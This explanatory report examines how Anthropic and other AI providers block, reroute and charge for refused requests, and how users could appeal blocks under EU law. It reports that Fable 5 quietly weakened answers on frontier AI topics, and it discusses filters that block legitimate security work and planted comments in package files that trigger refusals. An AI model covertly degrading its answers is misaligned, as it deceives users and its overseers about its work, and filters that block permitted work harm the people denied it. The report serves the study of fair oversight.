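Users get a visible notice for every category partly because they complained. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its 319-page system card, a document about the model's safety, revealed that the model would quietly weaken its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that the backlash began within hours. Users objected that they could receive a deliberately worse answer without knowing, which would also leave them unable to contest it. Anthropic apologised and, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison,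 promised that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason. Willison welcomed this but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

### The switch to a weaker model

In Anthropic's own apps, automatic fallback to a weaker model is on by default. According to Anthropic's help article on Fable 5 and 5.1, blocked biology requests currently go to Opus 5 and blocked offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. The app labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it, then keeps the conversation on that model until the user switches back. If she turns automatic switching off, a block pauses the conversation, and she can edit her message or send it to the weaker model herself. That may be the better setting for a security review, because she decides whether a weaker model is good enough before it does the work.

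On the API, the company that built the assistant has to set up fallback. It can let Anthropic choose a model for each refusal category or name up to three models itself. The response then contains a marker where one model took over from another, with both models' names and the category.

If the block comes partway through an answer that is being streamed (sent as the model writes it), the second model continues from the first one's unfinished answer. The developer could then get a review that Fable 5.1 started and Opus finished. Without streaming, the API discards the unfinished part and the second model answers from scratch.

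After a fallback, the API sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the model that answered. This lasts for about an hour and applies only to requests that also have fallback turned on. Anthropic calls this sticky routing, and it is meant to keep customers from paying on every turn for an attempt that would predictably fail again. For this purpose, the API stores a hash of the conversation so far and the name of the model that answered, but not the messages. Anthropic doesn't guarantee the routing, so the API may try the original model again at any time.

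Ten minutes after the block, the developer asks which licence the package has. Her question goes directly to Opus. No filter blocks anything on this turn, so the response contains no takeover marker or category. It still names the model, and the usage record shows that a fallback model ran. But if the assistant's makers display a notice only when they see the marker, she won't get one. A new conversation without the file should go to Fable 5.1 again, since its hash would be different, but she would have to know to start one.

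Fallback doesn't always happen. If the weaker model is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal and the name of a model to try directly. The fallback setting also doesn't carry over to requests that a tool makes to a model. An assistant that divides files among several helper agents could therefore get answers about some files from a weaker model and no answer about others, unless its developers had set up fallback for every helper.

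### Who pays for a block?

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic stopped charging for API refusals that came without any output, according to its *Claude Platform* (2026), a list of changes for programmers. It partly reversed this on 24 September, when its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) announced that charges would resume for three categories: "bio", "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction".

The charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. Someone who tests thousands of rewordings against the biology filter now pays for each one that is blocked. Anthropic chose these categories because it measures "low volumes of false positives" in them. That could mean few mistakes among all requests or few among the blocked ones. Only the second would reassure a customer who has just paid for a block, because a filter that flags very few requests can still be wrong about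 most of those it flags.

A charged refusal before any output costs the normal price of the input. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens. If the package's files and the rest of the context come to 200,000 tokens, a "bio" block before any output costs $2, not counting discounts for text the API has recently processed. A "cyber" block at the same point is free. If the filter stops the answer partway, the customer pays for the input and the output so far, whatever the category. An answer from a fallback model costs extra. Anthropic gives a credit for most models, but it covers only the cost of loading the conversation into the second model's cache, which stores text the model has already processed.

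Under these rules, a planted trigger could cost its victim money, though this is an inference because Anthropic doesn't describe such a case. A comment about biological weapons, like part of the Hades text, would probably produce a "bio" refusal. If a company's scanner met 500 packages of that size with such a comment, the company would pay $1,000 and get no analysis. Charging for refusals deters misuse when the person testing the filter pays, but here the target pays instead of the attacker. The comment could also leave the victim with a weaker model for the rest of the conversation, which may matter more than the $2 charge if that model misses the malware.

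Even an uncharged refusal counts towards the customer's rate limits, which cap how much the customer can send in a given time. Sticky routing limits the expense within one conversation, but it doesn't help a scanner that opens a new conversation for every package.

### Feedback and support

A chat user can report a mistaken block through "Send feedback". Anthropic invites reports when a block seems unrelated to any of the listed subjects, or when the filters repeatedly block legitimate work, and uses them to make the safeguards narrower. The help article doesn't promise a reply or a decision about the user's own request, so a report may eventually improve the filter without getting the developer her review.

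Programmers can also contact support. Anthropic's guide recommends doing this, with the request ID, when "reasoning_extraction" refusals persist after rewording. The ID is the most useful thing the developer could ask her assistant's makers to save, since it identifies one particular request. However, Fable 5.1 and 5.2 require 30-day data retention, so Anthropic might no longer have the context if she complains after that.

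### Verification for security work

Users can also seek permission in advance. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers security professionals access to advanced models with filters that block less. Since October 2026, it has had three levels: Defense, Red Team (for people who simulate attacks) and Specialized. An organisation applies once for all its staff. Individuals with a paid plan can apply only for Defense.

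Applicants must prove their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they meet the security requirements for their level. Anthropic aims to decide or ask for more information within seven business days. The programme normally requires data retention so that Anthropic can look for misuse, and people may review what its automated checks flag. Organisations already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos can stay exempt for now. By 15 December 2026, members at the Defense level must also adopt a phishing-resistant login method and stop using API keys, the codes that software uses to identify itself.

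Anthropic may turn down an organisation because of the work it does, doubts about who it is or the legal environment it operates in. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police, and it reviews applications for the Specialized level with the US government. It can also narrow or withdraw access later. The article gives no procedure for appealing a rejection.

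Anthropic's help article on Opus 5 and 5.5 still excludes Opus 5.5 from the programme, while the programme's page includes it. That page is probably right, since its October update announces the change, but someone arriving from a block notice might read the help article first and give up.

Verification may be the wrong remedy for the developer. The programme relaxes the cybersecurity filters, so it might make no difference if the weapons comment set off the biology filter. Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives verified organisations access to its most capable models for their research. A programmer at an ordinary software company wouldn't qualify. Some of the researchers whom Hades targeted might, but they would have to apply as biologists to solve a problem caused by a stranger's code comment.

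### A blocked programmer's complaint

techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is an angry account of what this is like in practice. In November 2026, the blogger, a senior product engineer, asked Claude Code for easy ways to improve the security of his own product. It found a problem that needed a one-line fix. He told it to go ahead, and then a safeguard stopped the work.

He looked at the verification programme and objected to the wait of several days, the loss of control over his data, the request for an identity document and the possibility of still being rejected. He points out that criminals don't apply for permission, since they can use models without safeguards. He eventually used GLM 5.3, a model with downloadable weights, which confirmed the problem, fixed it and checked the fix.

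Anthropic's list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity filters should and shouldn't stop classes fixing simple vulnerabilities as "benign use", so by that standard the block looks like a mistake. But the blogger also wants to adapt published attack code to see whether it works against his services. That is closer to developing exploits, which the list classes as "high-risk dual use" and the filters are supposed to block.

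His complaint also shows how little a user can learn from a block. He assumes that his request triggered the filter, and it may have, but text in a project file could also have done so. A coding agent reads project files as it works, and the filters on Anthropic's recent models check that text too. His post doesn't describe a test that would separate the two explanations, and he couldn't have told from the notice which was right.

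### Why the filters are so broad

Anthropic argues that the same security work can protect a system or break into one. Looking for a way into a network can be illegal or legitimate paid work, depending on who does it and with whose permission, and a filter can't reliably distinguish the two from the text. Anthropic therefore expects to block such work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts. It also gave Fable 5 a larger safety margin than earlier models, meaning that it blocks more requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

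After a report described a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says the technique had only given access to routine defensive work. In biology, the company gives a simpler reason for blocking requests, that misuse could be catastrophic. Even after Anthropic retrained its biology filter in August 2026, it still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

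techtipsy's strongest evidence is that GLM 5.3 did the job. If a freely available model can find and fix the same problem, blocking Claude gave the public little protection and cost an honest user his time. Anthropic partly agrees, since its list treats finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find as low-risk. Its main concern is with vulnerabilities that only the best models or top experts can find. The blogger's experience doesn't show that open models can do that too, so it is a better argument for a smaller safety margin than for removing the filters.

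When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Like the 0.05% figure for Sonnet 4.5, this covers all users and includes correct blocks, so it isn't an error rate.

### What other companies disclose

Microsoft gives programmers more help in finding the responsible text, because its Prompt Shields tool returns a separate verdict for each document. But those verdicts cover only planted instructions, and they go to the company that runs the application, which may not pass them on to the user.

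In Cohen's malware test, Google's Gemini API replaced a partly correct analysis with a refusal. Anthropic's guide likewise tells programmers to discard any partial output after a refusal. That is sensible if the output is dangerous, but in a case like Cohen's, following this advice would discard the best evidence that the model had understood the task.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, considers the account behind a request. It mentions "a range of account trust signals" among its ways of reducing false positives on Opus 5 and 5.5, but its refusal message has no field for them. Two developers could therefore submit the same package and get different results, and the one who was blocked would have no way to learn that her account was the reason.

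### Warnings, holds and bans

Warnings, holds and bans apply to an account or an organisation, unlike blocks. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* describes a separate procedure for each of the three.

| What happened | What the user can do |
|---|---|
| A filter blocked one request | Edit and retry, send feedback or contact support |
| Anthropic issued a warning | Email the company with the details and account information |
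| Anthropic put an organisation on hold | Log in and click "Request a review" |
| Anthropic banned the account | Log in with the banned account and fill out the appeal form |

The first row comes from the help articles and the guide to refusals, because the appeals page doesn't cover single blocks. For the other rows, Anthropic warns that replies are taking longer than normal. A banned user can still log in to delete the account and, in many cases, export data, but Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. So someone who wants to prove that a stranger's file was responsible should save her own copy of the conversation early.

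Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans on appeal, about one for every nine or ten appeals. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, about one for every 31.

The higher share in 2026 could mean that Anthropic banned more people by mistake, that more people with good cases appealed, or that reviewers became more generous. We can't tell which from the totals. Nor can we tell how many bans were wrong, because the number of appeals was only about 3.5% of the number of bans. Many of the accounts that didn't appeal may have belonged to spammers who opened new ones, while some honest users may never have found the form. The figures are even weaker evidence about mistakes by filters, because Anthropic also bans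 accounts for reasons such as signing up from an unsupported country.

Google's published limits also concern accounts and features. According to a summary of Google's help pages by No AI Lockout, a campaign website, users can appeal up to twice in some cases of a disabled account, and Google promises a decision on most Search restrictions in around two business days. The site cautions that neither situation is directly comparable to losing access to an AI chatbot.

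Planted text could in principle affect an account as well as a response. For API customers, Anthropic ties warnings to the level of violations across the whole account. It doesn't explain whether a block counts as a violation when the text that triggered it was in a file. If such blocks count, a company that scans packages for many customers could get a warning because it repeatedly finds malware containing comments about weapons, even though finding malware is its job.

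Since 20 October 2026, such a company has been able to tell Anthropic which of its customers each request is for. Anthropic can then restrict or ban one customer without cutting off the others, but this also ties the record more closely to one person, who may have done nothing except ask for a scan. The company can look up whether Anthropic has restricted or banned a customer, and can request access to a test version of a service that alerts the company when this happens. The customer may therefore depend on the company to learn what happened.

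## What would make an appeal against a block fair?

An appeal is fair only if the user learns what caused the block, sees enough of the evidence to answer it, and gets a decision from someone who can reverse the block and repair its effects. EU law requires most of this when a social network suspends an account, but probably not when a chatbot blocks a single request. The reviewer also needs a record of whose text set off the filter, which current block notices don't provide.

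### What each step requires

tanwe, in *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, describes an appeal that seems to have gone wrong at nearly every step. tanwe recruits cybersecurity staff and was pasting candidates' résumés into ChatGPT to sort them. The résumés contained phrases such as "exploit development", which described work the candidates had done for clients. OpenAI deactivated the account for "Cyber Abuse" and rejected the appeal with what looked like a form letter. tanwe blames the résumés, but this is a guess, and OpenAI's public reply only moved the case to a support ticket.

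If the guess is right, other people wrote the text that triggered the block, although all of it was in tanwe's own messages. The category "Cyber Abuse" didn't show whether the problem was a request, a résumé or something else. A useful notice would also show where the trigger was, such as in the user's message, an uploaded file or a page the assistant fetched. If the provider hasn't checked, it should say so in the notice, because otherwise the user will probably start by rewording a request that didn't cause the block.

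Access to the evidence matters more when the user has never seen the text that triggered the block. The hypothetical developer can't respond to a claim about a file she hasn't opened, so she needs at least its name and version. If the provider can't reliably tell where the file came from, the company that built her assistant has to supply its log.

tanwe offered OpenAI job postings, recruiting records and the original prompts. Evidence like this concerns the user's purpose, which a filter score can't establish. The user should be able to send it after learning the reason for the block, since the developer wouldn't otherwise know which of the 22 segments in her context she had to explain.

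The reviewer needs the power to reverse the decision and the means to test it. Someone who sees only the flagged paragraph and a high score will probably uphold the block, because the paragraph is about weapons. The reviewer therefore has to see the rest of the context and be able to run the filter without the paragraph. The remedy also has to come in time to be useful, which here means before the developer must decide whether to install the package.

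### The Digital Services Act

The final text of the Digital Services Act (DSA), from the Council of the EU (2022), sets different rules for different kinds of online service. A hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request. An online platform, such as a social network, is a hosting service that also makes the information public.

Article 17 applies to all hosting services. If a service restricts someone's content, payments, access or account because information they provided was illegal or broke its terms, it must give "a clear and specific statement of reasons". The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule involved, any use of automated tools and the ways to seek redress. It must also be precise enough for the user to pursue that redress effectively.

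Article 20 applies only to online platforms and generally exempts small companies. Users get at least six months to complain free of charge, and qualified staff must supervise the decision. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint shows that the user's "conduct does not warrant the measure taken". This rule would help someone blocked over a stranger's text, because she could accept that the text was forbidden and still argue that she had done nothing wrong.

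Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an independent certified body, free or for a nominal fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and its decision isn't binding. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees.

Lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot is a hosting service. Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that the user doesn't provide the text, because the model produces it. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, reply that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' prompts and lets them return to old conversations. Lorente and Gardhouse have the better argument for a saved chat history, since users write their prompts and expect to find them again. But they think only custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up and can publish, currently make ChatGPT an online platform. The DSA applies each rule only to the part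 of a service it covers. Articles 20 and 21 would therefore protect someone whose public GPT OpenAI had removed, but probably not someone blocked in a private chat.

In August 2026, the EU put ChatGPT under its strictest set of duties without settling this question. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* classifies ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" that must meet the extra requirements by January 2027. These include assessing risks to fundamental rights, but Articles 17, 20 and 21 don't mention search engines. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation rests on the search function and leaves the chat function's status open. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that search engines are hosting services, which would bring ChatGPT's search under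 Article 17, but scholars haven't agreed on this.

The wording of Article 17 is also a problem for third-party text. It requires reasons when the objection is to information "provided by the recipient of the service", meaning the user. tanwe provided the résumés by pasting them, but the developer only asked her assistant to check a package, and the assistant fetched the file. One could argue that she provided the file by pointing the assistant to it, but the DSA doesn't settle this. On a narrow reading, users would have a right to reasons if they had pasted the forbidden paragraph themselves, but not if their assistant had fetched it and they never saw it.

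It's also doubtful whether blocking one answer counts as any of the restrictions in Article 17, though suspending an account clearly does. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists actions against accounts, shared content, search results, GPTs and forum posts as examples of enforcement, but doesn't mention blocked answers. It also says OpenAI "may notify" users of its reasons, although OpenAI must do so where Article 17 applies.

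Some weaker rules cover every intermediary service, including search engines. Article 14 requires companies to describe their moderation tools in their terms and to apply restrictions with due regard for users' rights. Article 12 requires them to let users choose a means of contact that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* names an AI chat interface as the contact point for EU users and adds a telephone number. Neither article entitles the developer to a decision on her block.

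### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) focuses instead on how a decision affects a person. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, a note on a credit-scoring case, explains that Article 22 covers decisions made without human involvement that have legal effects or affect someone significantly. A company may still make such decisions in some cases, such as when a contract requires them, but it must then let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their personal data and, for such decisions, to meaningful information about the logic involved.

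The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on that information in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit as insufficient. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision". CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that the scoring company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, but not the algorithm itself. If the company claims that some of the information is a business secret, an authority or court must see it and weigh both sides' interests.

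By the same standard, "declined for safety reasons" would be too little explanation for a decision that Article 22 covers. But most single blocks probably aren't significant enough to qualify. The phone contract in the Austrian case would have cost only €10 a month, so a decision can qualify even when little money is at stake. Still, being refused a phone contract is more serious than having to ask a question again. A block that stops urgent work might be significant enough, and courts would have to decide where to draw the line.

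Courts have already applied these rules to restricted social media accounts. X's automated system flagged a post by Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic, as a possible breach of its policy on child abuse. X then made his account harder to find without telling him, a practice known as shadow banning. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, he learned of this only when other users said they couldn't find him. In July 2024, a court in Amsterdam ordered X to explain the automated decision or, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reports, pay €4,000 a day until it did. The next day the same court ruled that X had also broken Article 17 of the DSA. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*, believes this was the first award of damages under that law.

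BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices* describes a similar ruling against Meta by a court in Ghent, which found that Meta hadn't told a user about its automated decisions or the logic behind them. In April 2026, an appeal court ordered X to give a user extensive access to personal data after an automated restriction that was only temporary, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data*.

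These cases make it plausible that Article 22 also covers the automatic suspension of a chatbot account, especially one that someone needs for work. They don't prove it, because they involved social media accounts, and losing one of those also cuts a person off from an audience. If an employee reviewed the evidence before the suspension, Article 22 might not apply.

People's right to a copy of their data doesn't depend on how serious the decision was. The developer could therefore request the log entries linked to her account after a single block, though she might have to ask the company that built her assistant instead of the provider. She could receive the record of the block without the text that caused it, because a score and a category stored with her account are probably her personal data, while a stranger's code comment may not be.

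### The AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Annex III lists the uses covered, such as hiring, credit scoring and admission to education. A chatbot's safety filter isn't on the list, so Article 86 normally doesn't cover blocks or suspended accounts. It might apply if an employer fed records of blocked requests into a system for evaluating its staff.

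The EU amended the act in 2026 and delayed some of its rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the obligations for Annex III systems moved from 2 August 2026 to December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* specifies that the delay concerns the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it still seems to apply from 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are delayed, so the right in Article 86 may be hard to use before 2 December 2027.

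The next table gives the most likely reach of each provision for a user in the EU.

| Provision | One blocked request | Suspended chatbot account |
|---|---|---|
| DSA Article 17: reasons | Doubtful | Yes, if the chatbot is a hosting service and the user provided the text |
| DSA Articles 20 and 21: complaint and outside review | Almost certainly not | Only if the suspension concerns a public feature, such as published GPTs |
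| GDPR Article 15: copy of personal data | Yes | Yes |
| GDPR Articles 15 and 22: explanation and human review | Usually not | Possibly, if no person made the decision |
| AI Act Article 86: explanation | No | Normally not |

The developer's best legal tool after a single block is therefore a request for her own data. A provider would offer a proper appeal only voluntarily or because its contracts require one.

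### An appeal record for the package

An appeal record combines the origin of each segment with the results of rerunning the filter. The record below is for the developer's block and uses invented values. The values for loader.py match the earlier examples.

| Field | Value | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Block | 12 June 2026, 14:03:40 UTC, input check, category "bio" | The provider |
| Filter | Version of 2 June 2026, threshold 0.80 | The provider |
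| Context | 22 segments, each with a hash, a role and a source | The provider for hashes and roles, the assistant's software for sources |
| Suspect segment | No. 14, a tool result, example-parser 2.4.1, src/loader.py, hash 7c1e09…b25d | The assistant's software, and the package index if its copy matches |
| Author of the comment | Unknown | Nobody |
| Full context, five runs | 0.84 to 0.86 | The provider |
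| Comment deleted | 0.60 | The provider |
| Comment replaced with neutral text | 0.61 | The provider |
| Developer's question replaced with "Describe this package" | 0.84 | The provider |
| Any other single segment deleted | 0.81 or higher | The provider |
| Confidence that the comment was a cause | High | The provider |
| Confidence that the file came from the package | High once the copies match | The reviewer |

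The record has separate confidence scores for the cause and the origin because they rest on different evidence. Deleting the comment lowers the score by about 0.25, while repeated runs differ by only 0.02, so chance can't explain the drop. The origin is much less certain until someone compares the file with a public copy. The record has no confidence score for the user's intent because a number would look like a measurement, but the reviewer has to judge intent from the user's request and behaviour.

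The provider vouches for all the scores, including those that could show it made a mistake. An outside reviewer would need to be able to run the same filter version on the same text, or at least on a random sample of cases.

### How a reviewer would decide

With this record, the reviewer could work through the appeal as follows:

1. The full context still scores about 0.85, so the reviewer is testing the same filter that blocked the developer.
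2. The block disappears if the comment is gone but remains if her question changes. The comment was necessary for the block, and her wording wasn't.
3. The reviewer downloads version 2.4.1 from the package index and calculates the hash of loader.py. It matches, so the comment was in the published file.
4. The reviewer reads her request without the comment. It asks for a security review, which the provider's policy allows.
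5. Nothing in the rest of the conversation suggests that she wanted the comment's question answered.

The reviewer should reverse the decision. The filter correctly detected text about weapons in the context, but it blocked a request that the policy allows. If the developer had later asked for an answer to the comment's question, the first three findings would be the same but the outcome would be different.

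Pasted text takes more work to trace. In tanwe's case, the record would label everything as a user message, so the reviewer would need copies of the résumés from the candidates' applications to check for the passages suspected of triggering the block. Without those passages, the request is only to sort job applicants. If they appear in the copies and the score falls below the threshold when they are removed, the reviewer could accept that other people wrote the trigger.

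### Catching a false claim of third-party origin

Some users will blame a third party for text they wrote themselves. The provider can easily catch the simplest cases by checking its log. If a user types a question about weapons and later claims that it came from a web page, the log will contain a user message and no tool call that fetched such a page.

A user who builds his own application can mislabel his text as a tool result and invent an address for it. The reviewer can look up the address, and if the file is missing or its hash doesn't match, the claim lacks support. The user may still be telling the truth, because web pages change and package indexes remove malware. The reviewer should look for an archived copy or ask the index whether it kept the removed file before concluding that the user invented the source.

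A public copy can also be fake, since the user might add the text to his own website after the block and then cite it as the source. If the tool's operator holds the signing key, the reviewer can detect this by comparing the edited page's hash with the one signed when the page arrived. If the user holds the key, the reviewer needs an independent record of when the page changed.

Someone who publishes a package with his own question hidden inside is the hardest to catch, because the address, hash and signatures are all genuine. Besides the package's publishing history, the reviewer can look for repetition, but how much it proves depends on the user's job. Suppose an ordinary developer meets a planted comment in one package out of 1,000. The chance of meeting exactly three in 20 packages is

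1,140 × 0.001³ × 0.999¹⁷ ≈ 0.0000011

or about one in 900,000. The number 1,140 is how many ways there are to choose three packages out of 20. For a malware analyst who finds such comments in one package out of ten, the same calculation gives 19%. Three appeals in a short time would therefore be suspicious from the developer and routine from the analyst.

Reviewers will still miss some false claims, but the damage is limited if a successful appeal clears the user's account and doesn't get the hidden question answered.

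The DSA allows platforms, after a warning, to stop handling complaints from people who frequently make "manifestly unfounded" ones. It defines these as complaints that a layperson could see were baseless without any real analysis. A complaint that misstates a text's origin wouldn't meet that definition if only a hash comparison could expose the false claim. The rule is therefore a weak deterrent against lying about origin, but it also protects users who are honestly mistaken about it.

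### Would explanations help attackers?

Detailed explanations of blocks could help attackers evade the filter if the provider gives them automatically. Suppose an attacker is looking for a version of a forbidden request that the filter will miss, and puts 20 versions in 20 files. An ordinary block notice shows only that something triggered the filter. A notice that lists every file capable of causing a block would show the attacker which of the 20 versions the filter misses. Exact scores would help even more, because the attacker could see whether a change had moved a still-blocked version closer to the threshold.

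The reviewer needs the full record. The user needs only the policy category and the suspect segment's origin and hash, so the provider can withhold the scores, the threshold and the exact passage. The provider could tell the developer, "Text in src/loader.py, which your assistant opened, was the main cause of the block, rather than your own message." She could then inspect the file, report it or continue without it.

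An attacker would still learn which file was responsible. The provider can make this less useful by revealing the source of a block only after an appeal, naming one segment at a time and limiting how many appeals an account can make. Automated searches for wording that gets past a block can take thousands of attempts, so a delay of even an hour per answer makes appeals nearly useless for such searches. Honest users would have to wait too, which is a good reason to let them retry without the suspect file in the meantime.

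Showing evidence only to the reviewer is less fair to the user, because she can't correct a mistake she can't see. For example, the assistant might have opened an altered copy of loader.py on her computer instead of the published one. She could discover this from the file name and hash. A hash reveals nothing about how the filter works, so there is little reason to withhold it. If the source is a confidential document in her employer's library, the provider could tell her only that the source is in the library and give the title to the library's administrator.

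The provider also shouldn't be the only judge of what it may keep secret. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, an authority or court decides this, and an independent appeals body could do the same for blocks. That body would need a firm right to see the evidence. The Sun (Malaysia)'s *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases* reports that Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes under the DSA, has complained that platforms often responded late and gave it too little information. The centre named YouTube as the worst, and YouTube strongly disputed its findings.

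### Privacy and cost

Someone has to keep the text in order to rerun a filter on it. A context can contain medical letters, unpublished code or emails from people who have never used the chatbot. The DSA gives platform users at least six months to complain. Keeping every context that long would create a large store of private material to protect users from an occasional mistake. If companies kept contexts for only 30 days, as Anthropic requires for its recent Fable models, the evidence could be gone five months before a six-month deadline.

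The provider could keep hashes and let the user keep the text. If the developer appeals, she submits the 22 segments and the provider checks each one against its hash. She decides whether a reviewer may read her files. Her assistant would have to save the text, and its maker would have to supply the system instructions. The provider should also mix a secret value into each hash so that someone who obtained the hashes couldn't work out short messages by guessing.

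The provider could instead run the tests immediately after each block, save the scores and delete the text. If a context like the developer's needs 46 runs and 0.05% of requests are blocked, as on Sonnet 4.5, the filter would run about 2.3% more often (46 × 0.05%). The extra computation would exceed 2.3% if blocked contexts are longer than average, and a filter that blocked 1% of requests would run 46% more often. The saved scores would also be of limited use if the reviewer later wanted to test something else, such as a pair of files.

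Human review is more expensive. Suppose a provider handles a billion requests a day and blocks 0.05% of them, or 500,000. If users appeal 3.5% of the blocks, roughly the ratio of appeals to account bans at Anthropic in early 2026, there would be 17,500 appeals a day. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take about 550 people working eight hours a day. The true number could be much lower, because a block matters less than a ban, or higher, because newer filters block more.

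Most blocks don't need a human reviewer, though. If an automatic test shows that a file caused the block, the assistant can offer to continue without it. If this resolves nine out of ten appeals, about 55 reviewers would still be needed for the rest. The provider should assign them to cases where the effects of a mistake would last longest, such as when a block leads to an account warning or suspension. A 90-day appeal to an outside body makes sense for a lost account, but not for one interrupted security review.

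### Matching the remedy to the finding

Applying the same remedy to every successful appeal would often be wrong. For example, if the provider only reruns the developer's request, the same comment will trigger the block again.

| Finding | Blocked request | Charge and account | Other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's text caused the block, and the policy allows the request | Retry without the passage | Refund, remove any warning | Notify the document's host |
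| The user's own words caused it, and the policy allows them | Retry as written | Refund, remove any warning | Use the case to correct the filter |
| The user's words and a document caused it together | Allow it only if a full answer would be safe | No warning without evidence of bad intent | None |
| The user hid a forbidden request in a file | Keep the block | Keep the charge and any warning | Notify the host if the file is public |
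| The cause is still unclear | Offer a retry without the suspect segment | Refund, no warning | Keep the record in case the problem recurs |

When the cause of a block is unclear, the provider should not charge the user for it or count it against her account. The provider chose the filter and holds most of the evidence, and the user can't run the tests herself. This rule doesn't cover whether the answer is safe to give.

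A retry of the developer's request should remove only the comment, or report loader.py as unchecked if the software can't separate the comment from the code. Her refund would be about $2 at the size assumed earlier, so an automatic credit would be cheaper than having someone discuss it.

A provider that removes a warning must also undo its effects. If the block made the filter more sensitive for her account, the provider must restore the earlier setting. It must also send a correction to any company that received the warning, such as the maker of her assistant. Otherwise she could win her appeal and still face more blocks.

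The notice to the host is meant to protect other people who might download the package. Article 16 of the DSA requires hosting services to accept reports of illegal content from anyone. A report should explain why the content is illegal and include its exact location, the sender's name and email address, and a statement of good faith. Malware would normally qualify, but a comment about weapons in an otherwise harmless package might not. The reviewer should therefore have the code examined before asking for its removal.

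If the host removes the package, it may have to give the publisher a statement of reasons. The publisher could also need an appeal, because the worms that carried such comments in 2026 used stolen keys to publish under other people's names.
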